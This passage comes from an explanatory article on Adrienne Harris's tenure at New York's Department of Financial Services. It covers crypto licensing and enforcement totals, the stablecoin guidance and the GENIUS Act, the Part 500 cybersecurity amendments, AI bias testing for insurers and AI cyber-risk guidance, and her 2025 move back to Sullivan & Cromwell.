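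Companies complained that getting licensed took too long. By April 2023 only 33 had a BitLicense or crypto trust charter, and DFS had granted six BitLicenses since Harris's confirmation. One New York founder told Schwartz that the company could not afford to wait three years while paying lawyers, and was looking at the Cayman Islands instead. "Speed is not the metric," Harris said, though she agreed that DFS should be efficient. Matthew Homer, a former DFS official, thought New York was still the best place for a company that wanted to be regulated, since Congress had provided no alternative.

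Harris often pointed out that DFS had kept out FTX, the exchange whose collapse in November 2022 wiped out many customers' savings. But FTX's American arm had applied for a trust charter only six months earlier, and others complained of waiting three years. An honest company that applied at the same time would probably still have been waiting, so FTX's absence may be weaker evidence of DFS's good judgement than Harris implied.

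DFS used guidance to explain to licensed companies how it interpreted the rules. Harris told PYMNTS that it had issued 11 pieces of crypto guidance during her tenure. The most influential, from June 2022, covered stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value. Issuers had to back every dollar of tokens with a dollar of safe assets, such as short-term Treasury bills, and keep these separate from their own money. They also had to redeem tokens at face value, normally within two business days, and have an accountant check the reserves monthly. TerraUSD, a stablecoin that relied on an algorithm instead of such reserves, had collapsed weeks earlier.

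Congress passed the GENIUS Act, the first federal stablecoin law, in July 2025. Harris called it "a copy and paste" of New York's framework, agreeing with an interviewer who had just said much the same. She has a good case on reserves, because the act, like New York's framework, requires full backing in cash, short-term Treasuries and similar assets, with monthly checks by accountants.

But the law also bars issuers from paying interest to holders, gives holders priority if an issuer goes bankrupt, and generally moves issuers with more than $10 billion in tokens under federal supervision, none of which the guidance did. New York supplied a working model only for the core of the law. *Top New York regulator Adrienne Harris optimistic about a federal stablecoin deal* (Schwartz, 2024) reported that Harris had also lobbied for states to keep a role. Under the law, smaller issuers can still choose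 a state regulator whose rules meet the federal standard.

### Enforcement against crypto companies

DFS had been able to penalise crypto licensees since 2015 but had never done so before Harris. Its first penalty, in 2022, was against Robinhood's crypto business, which had fallen behind in reviewing suspicious transactions. In January 2023 it penalised Coinbase, which had a backlog of more than 100,000 alerts. Coinbase had also taken five months to report a theft from customers' accounts, despite a 72-hour deadline, according to White & Case's *New York State Department of Financial Services and Coinbase reach $100 Million*.

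The sums that DFS and Harris quoted for these cases often combine different kinds of money:

| Company | Penalty paid to the state | Required spending on compliance | Money for customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinhood | $30 million | | |
| Coinbase | $50 million | At least $50 million | |
| Gemini | $37 million | | $40 million contribution, plus assets returned through a bankruptcy |

Harris usually called Coinbase a $100 million case. Willkie (2023), a law firm's summary, shows that Coinbase had to spend half of this on its own compliance within two years. In January 2024 she told legislators that DFS had collected more than $140 million in penalties from crypto companies, including these two, which had together paid $80 million. She probably counted Coinbase's compliance spending as a penalty.

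In February 2023, DFS ordered Paxos, a New York trust company, to stop issuing a stablecoin called BUSD. The coin, which had been worth more than $20 billion at its peak, carried the brand of Binance, a huge exchange that had no New York licence. The order followed reports that Binance had misused collateral behind a related token. Critics objected that DFS itself had approved BUSD. Harris later described the order as the first action by any regulator in the world against Binance, but it applied to Paxos, not Binance.

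The settlement with Gemini involved by far the largest sum. Customers of Gemini's Earn programme had lent their crypto to another company, Genesis, in return for interest. Genesis froze withdrawals in November 2022 and went bankrupt two months later. In the February 2024 settlement, Gemini promised to return at least $1.1 billion to customers through the Genesis bankruptcy and to contribute $40 million of its own, according to Claims Journal's *Winklevoss's Gemini to Return $1.1B to Customers in New York Settlement* (2024). PYMNTS's *New York DFS Announces Settlement With Gemini Trust* reported that Gemini said the assets were worth $1.8 billion at that month's prices.

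Customers received all their original tokens in May and June 2024, according to Baker McKenzie's *The Rise and Fall of the SEC's Case Against the Winklevoss's Gemini* (2026). Harris put the total at more than $2.1 billion and credited DFS's crypto team. The higher figure reflects the rise in crypto prices, and nearly all the assets came from Genesis's bankruptcy, which also involved other creditors and regulators. Getting everything back was still an unusually good result for customers of a failed crypto lender. But they had waited about 18 months, and the product they used came from a company that DFS supervised.

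Harris's main restitution total, the achievement she most often said she was proud of, excludes the Gemini money. By October 2025 she put that total at more than $725 million. It includes payments to consumers and health care providers, from both complaints and enforcement actions. The $344.4 million she reported through 2023 and the roughly $228 million for 2024 add up to about $572 million, but in February 2025 she gave the running total as $645 million. DFS may have revised its older figures or added some early 2025 payments, but she did not explain the difference in her testimony.

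## What did she require on AI and cyber risk, and why did she leave in 2025?

In November 2023, DFS tightened its cybersecurity regulation, which binds the firms it licenses and covers AI only as part of their general security. In July 2024, it told insurers how to check their AI models for unlawful discrimination, and in October it told all licensed firms how AI changes the threat from hackers. Harris left DFS a year later.

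### The cybersecurity regulation

DFS released the regulation, known as Part 500, in March 2017, before Harris's tenure, and it took full effect two years later. According to Gibson Dunn's *New York Department of Financial Services Finalizes Second Amendment to Cybersecurity Regulation*, DFS began a thorough review in July 2022. It published three drafts and held two comment periods before issuing the final amendment on 1 November 2023.

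Firms already had to assess their own cyber risks, protect their systems accordingly and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The amendment added new duties, and DFS can fine a firm that neglects them. Alston & Bird (2023), a law firm that thought many companies would find the changes onerous, singled out several. Firms must now:

- report ransomware attacks and any extortion payments they make;
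- require multi-factor authentication, meaning a second proof of identity besides a password, much more widely;
- keep an inventory of their information systems;
- have their highest-ranking executive sign the yearly statement on compliance, together with the head of information security.

A firm must report an extortion payment within 24 hours (Orrick, 2023). Having to sign the annual compliance filing gives a chief executive a personal reason to ask whether the security staff have done their work.

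DFS set stricter requirements for larger firms. It created a "Class A" category for companies with at least $20 million in New York revenue and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total revenue. These companies also need independent audits and better tools for detecting intruders. Firms with fewer than 20 employees are exempt from several requirements.

The duties took effect in stages, beginning with incident reports in December 2023, according to Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023). The last deadline, for the wider authentication and the inventories, was 1 November 2025, two weeks after Harris left, so her successor had to enforce it. New York was still enforcing the regulation in November 2026, when it fined Rocket Mortgage $2 million and another mortgage company, Mr. Cooper, $4.75 million, according to Insurance Journal's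 *New York Fines Rocket Mortgage and Mr. Cooper $6.75M for Cybersecurity Violations* (2026).

### AI in insurance

The law generally lets insurers sort people by risk, but not by race, national origin or certain other protected characteristics. A model can break this rule without anyone intending it, because other data may correlate with those characteristics. Hilton (2024), in *NY regulators focus on potential for AI discrimination by insurers*, gave the example of an algorithm that uses musical taste as a proxy for race.

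On 17 January 2024, Harris published a draft circular letter on the problem. She said that greater efficiency in underwriting (deciding whom to insure and on what terms) and in pricing "should never come at the expense of consumer protection". DFS adopted the final version on 11 July.

The letter is addressed to every insurer authorised in New York, including health maintenance organisations and non-profit health insurers. Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says* put the number at about 1,960 companies. The letter covers AI systems and external consumer data, meaning information an insurer uses to supplement or replace traditional evidence of risk. Motor vehicle reports, prescription records and criminal history searches do not count as external data.

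DFS uses circular letters to tell the industry how it reads existing law, in this case the bans on unfair discrimination and the rules on corporate governance, audits and records. A circular letter does not change the law, as Debevoise's *NYDFS Adopts Final Circular on Use of AI or External Data* (2024) explained, but an insurer would be unwise to treat this one as mere advice. DFS may examine insurers' models, its letters often indicate what it will enforce next, and courts have historically given some deference to its interpretations.

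The test is also demanding because of its timing. Alvarez, Baysinger and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *NYDFS Adopts Circular Letter on the Use of AI in Insurance* that DFS expected an insurer to establish that a system was not unfairly discriminatory before using it, while other regulators prohibited discriminatory outcomes.

### The test for unfair discrimination

The assessment has three steps:

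1. **Compare the outcomes.** The insurer checks whether its data or model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group, or on some customers compared with others in a similar situation. If it finds no such effect, it can stop.
2. **Explain the difference.** If there is an effect, the insurer looks for a legitimate, lawful and fair reason. If it finds none, it must change how it uses the data or model and start again.
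3. **Look for an alternative.** Even with a good reason, the insurer must search for a less discriminatory variable or method that would reasonably meet its business needs. If it finds one, it should adopt it and repeat the test. If not, it must search again at least once a year.

DFS suggested several statistics for the comparison. The simplest is the adverse impact ratio, which is one group's rate of favourable outcomes divided by another's.

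As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose a life insurer's model approves 60% of applicants in group A and 45% in group B, a ratio of 0.75 (45 ÷ 60). The insurer must find out why. If the gap comes from a variable that doesn't help predict deaths, the insurer must change the model. If the variable does help, the insurer must still look for a substitute. If another model predicts deaths about as well but approves 58% of group A and 52% of group B, a ratio of about 0.90, the insurer should switch to it.

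DFS set no cut-off for the ratio and left insurers to choose thresholds that suit the product and the use. Federal employment guidelines from 1978, by contrast, treated anything below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact. The flexibility makes sense for products as different as car insurance and annuities, but it also means that two insurers could both find a ratio of 0.75, below the federal threshold, and disagree about whether it needed explaining.

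Insurers also need to know which group each person belongs to, but they often lack this information. In 1964, New York banned questions about race, colour, creed and national origin on insurance forms. DFS told insurers that they did not have to collect more personal data, and could use what they had or infer the rest with accepted statistical methods. It mentioned one such method without endorsing it. The method estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from how common their surname is in that group and the racial make-up of their neighbourhood.

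No such method exists for many other characteristics. Debevoise concluded that the testing would in practice cover race and perhaps sex. An insurer could therefore pass the test even if its model treated people of a particular creed unfairly.

The letter also makes the board responsible for the overall results and senior managers responsible for the daily work. An insurer remains responsible for models it buys from a vendor and cannot rely on the vendor's assurance that they are fair. When it turns someone down or charges more, it must name the source of the information behind the decision and disclose whether it uses AI or external data. It cannot cite the secrecy of a vendor's algorithm as an excuse for giving a vague reason.

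### What the comments changed

Insurers responded cautiously to the draft. Ellen Melchionni, president of the New York Insurance Association, told Insurance Journal that it was important that DFS had asked for feedback first (quoted in Carrier Management, 2024). The Life Insurance Council of New York supported the aim of preventing unlawful outcomes but wanted DFS to recognise the benefits of responsible AI.

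Consumer advocates were more supportive. Birny Birnbaum of the Center for Economic Justice said DFS's guidance was what the national association of state insurance regulators "should have produced". Consumer Reports' *Proposed Circular on the use of AI and ECDIS in Insurance* (2024) strongly supported the draft but asked DFS to go further. It argued that developers can usually build many models that do a job equally well, so a less discriminatory one almost always exists. It called for insurers to search for that model whenever they develop one, whether or not they had already found a disparity. It also called for the rules to cover marketing, claims and fraud checks, and for customers to have a right to human review.

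The American Academy of Actuaries raised more technical concerns. In its *Proposed Circular on the use of AIS and ECDIS in Insurance* (2024), it warned that every variable affects protected groups at least slightly differently, and asked how large a difference had to be to matter. It also wanted DFS to define "proxy". To an actuary, a variable is a proxy if it predicts losses because it tracks a protected group, but many variables that correlate with a group also predict losses in their own right.

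Mayer Brown's *New York State Department of Financial Services Adopts AI Guidance* (2024) gives the clearest account of what DFS changed:

| Subject | Draft, January 2024 | Final letter, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxies | Insurers must show that external data are not a proxy for a protected group | Insurers must evaluate the correlation and consider whether a business necessity requires the data |
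| Data for testing | Unclear whether insurers must collect more | No need to collect more |
| Less discriminatory alternatives | One search | A search at least every year if the first finds nothing |
| Applicants who fail to qualify for AI-based underwriting | No deadline for an explanation | Insurers must explain within 15 days |

The change on proxies helped insurers most, because showing that data are not a proxy is harder than considering whether they are necessary. The yearly search partly met Consumer Reports' request, but applied only to models that had already shown a disparity. DFS refused to relax its expectations of boards or its rules on vendors. It did not answer the actuaries' question about how large a difference must be to matter, and it limited the letter to underwriting and pricing.

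That limit matters a lot in health insurance. Eric Linzer, head of the New York Health Plan Association, told Newsday that health plans seldom use AI for underwriting and pricing but have used it to check claims for fraud and find gaps in patients' care. He welcomed the flexible approach, which probably required little of his members.

### AI and cyberattacks

On 16 October 2024, DFS wrote to the firms that Part 500 covers to explain how they should apply the existing regulation to AI. Skeath, McMurrough and Lauber write in *New York* (2025) that Part 500 covers all firms that need a licence or similar authorisation under the state's banking, insurance or financial services laws. The letter added no requirements and was not binding, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *NYDFS Issues Letter Highlighting Cybersecurity Risks of AI*. DFS had touched on AI in 2023 when it answered comments on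 the amendment.

DFS described four risks. Criminals can use AI to imitate a colleague's voice or face, and to find and exploit weaknesses faster. Firms that adopt AI also gather large stores of personal data worth stealing and depend on more outside suppliers, any of which could let an attacker in.

Data Protection Report lists the recommended defences, most of which are familiar ones adapted to AI. Staff should learn to recognise AI-assisted deception and log in with digital certificates or physical security keys, which a fake voice cannot reproduce. Firms should hold less data and watch their AI products for odd queries that may be attempts to extract private information. Goodwin (2024) noted that DFS also saw substantial benefits in using AI for security.

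The letter is not binding, but Part 500 requires firms to keep their risk assessments current, so a firm that never considered AI-generated impostors might be violating the regulation.

When DFS published the letter, Harris said that AI helped businesses detect and respond to attacks, but also let criminals work at greater scale and speed. She has also said that DFS issues guidance when firms' questions on a subject build up, and has acknowledged that small firms find the subject harder to manage.

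Harris addressed AI risks from unfair insurance decisions, AI-assisted fraud and hacking, and how firms handle data and suppliers. Her known statements on AI are limited to finance and do not cover the dangers that some researchers see in the most advanced models, such as help with making biological weapons or a loss of human control.

Both AI letters remain in effect until DFS withdraws or replaces them, and New York's regulators have continued to work on AI. Law360's *NY Flags AI Models As Cyber Risk Review Factor For Banks* reports that a top state regulator cited the launch of powerful new models as a reason for banks and insurers to update their risk assessments. Insurance Journal's *New York Regulator Wants to Know How AI Is Being Used* (2026) describes an inquiry that December into AI agents that deal with consumers.

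DFS also gained a role in overseeing AI developers through the RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025. The state law covers the most advanced AI models and places an oversight office in the department. By September 2026 New York had appointed Marc Gilman to oversee compliance with the act, according to Beinsure's *New York opens AI office* (2026).

### Leaving DFS

Hochul announced on 29 September 2025 that Harris had decided to leave, and her last day was 17 October. Harris told the Financial Times that she had always planned to step down after four years. She said politics and events elsewhere in the country had played no part in the decision, Banking Dive reported.

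The dates fit her explanation, since she had taken over in September 2021. Schwartz (2025), in *Top crypto regulator Adrienne Harris steps down*, wrote that Donald Trump's return to office had reduced her national profile, and that DFS's gradual approach to crypto seemed minor compared with the new administration's many initiatives. Those changes could have made the job less attractive, but they are not evidence that she left because of them. She told the Financial Times that financial regulation should be free of ideology.

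Hochul made Kaitlin Asrow acting superintendent from 18 October and did not name a permanent successor in the announcement. Asrow had run the department's research and innovation division, which oversees crypto companies, since February 2022. Before that she led policy on data and AI at the Federal Reserve, and she had earlier worked for the Financial Health Network, a nonprofit where Harris was once a board member. Hochul's choice favored continuity, since Asrow had built the crypto unit that Harris often cited.

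### Was she the longest-serving superintendent?

DFS called Harris "the longest-serving Superintendent" in its press release, which InsuranceNewsNet's *Governor Hochul Announces Superintendent Adrienne A. Harris to Depart* (2025) reproduces. American Banker's *New York's top financial regulator steps down* makes the same claim but limits it to DFS.

With that limit the claim is right, though only narrowly by some ways of counting. Benjamin Lawsky, the first superintendent, came closest. He ran DFS from its opening in October 2011 until June 2015, about three years and eight months, while Harris ran it for about four years and one month. Without her four months as acting superintendent, her lead shrinks to a few weeks at most. Counting from Lawsky's Senate confirmation in May 2011, before the department opened, would give him slightly more than four years, almost the same as Harris.

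Sullivan & Cromwell went further and called her the longest-serving superintendent "in New York's history". That claim is wrong if it includes the heads of the departments DFS replaced. Frederick Kilburn was superintendent of banks from 1896 to 1907, and Joseph Broderick from 1929 to 1934.

### Back to the law firm

On the day of the announcement, Harris told Politico that she would take time off before her next job. "My checking account will tell me how much time I get," she joked. She took less than two weeks. On 30 October, Sullivan & Cromwell announced that she had returned as policy advisor and of counsel, a title for senior lawyers who are neither partners nor associates.

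The firm said she would strengthen its regulatory, advisory and enforcement work for financial clients. These clients include banks and fintech companies, the kinds of business she had just supervised. In 2021, her opponents had feared that she would favour the companies that used to pay her. A regulator who expects to work for an industry's lawyers may also have a reason to go easy on that industry, though nothing in the firm's announcement suggests that Harris did.

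New York's ethics law deals with part of the problem. It bars former officials for two years from appearing before their old agency or accepting pay for work on matters before it, and permanently from working on matters they handled personally. It does not stop Harris from advising clients about other regulators, or her colleagues from representing clients at DFS.

Sullivan & Cromwell added that she would return to academic work and board service, but named no university or company.
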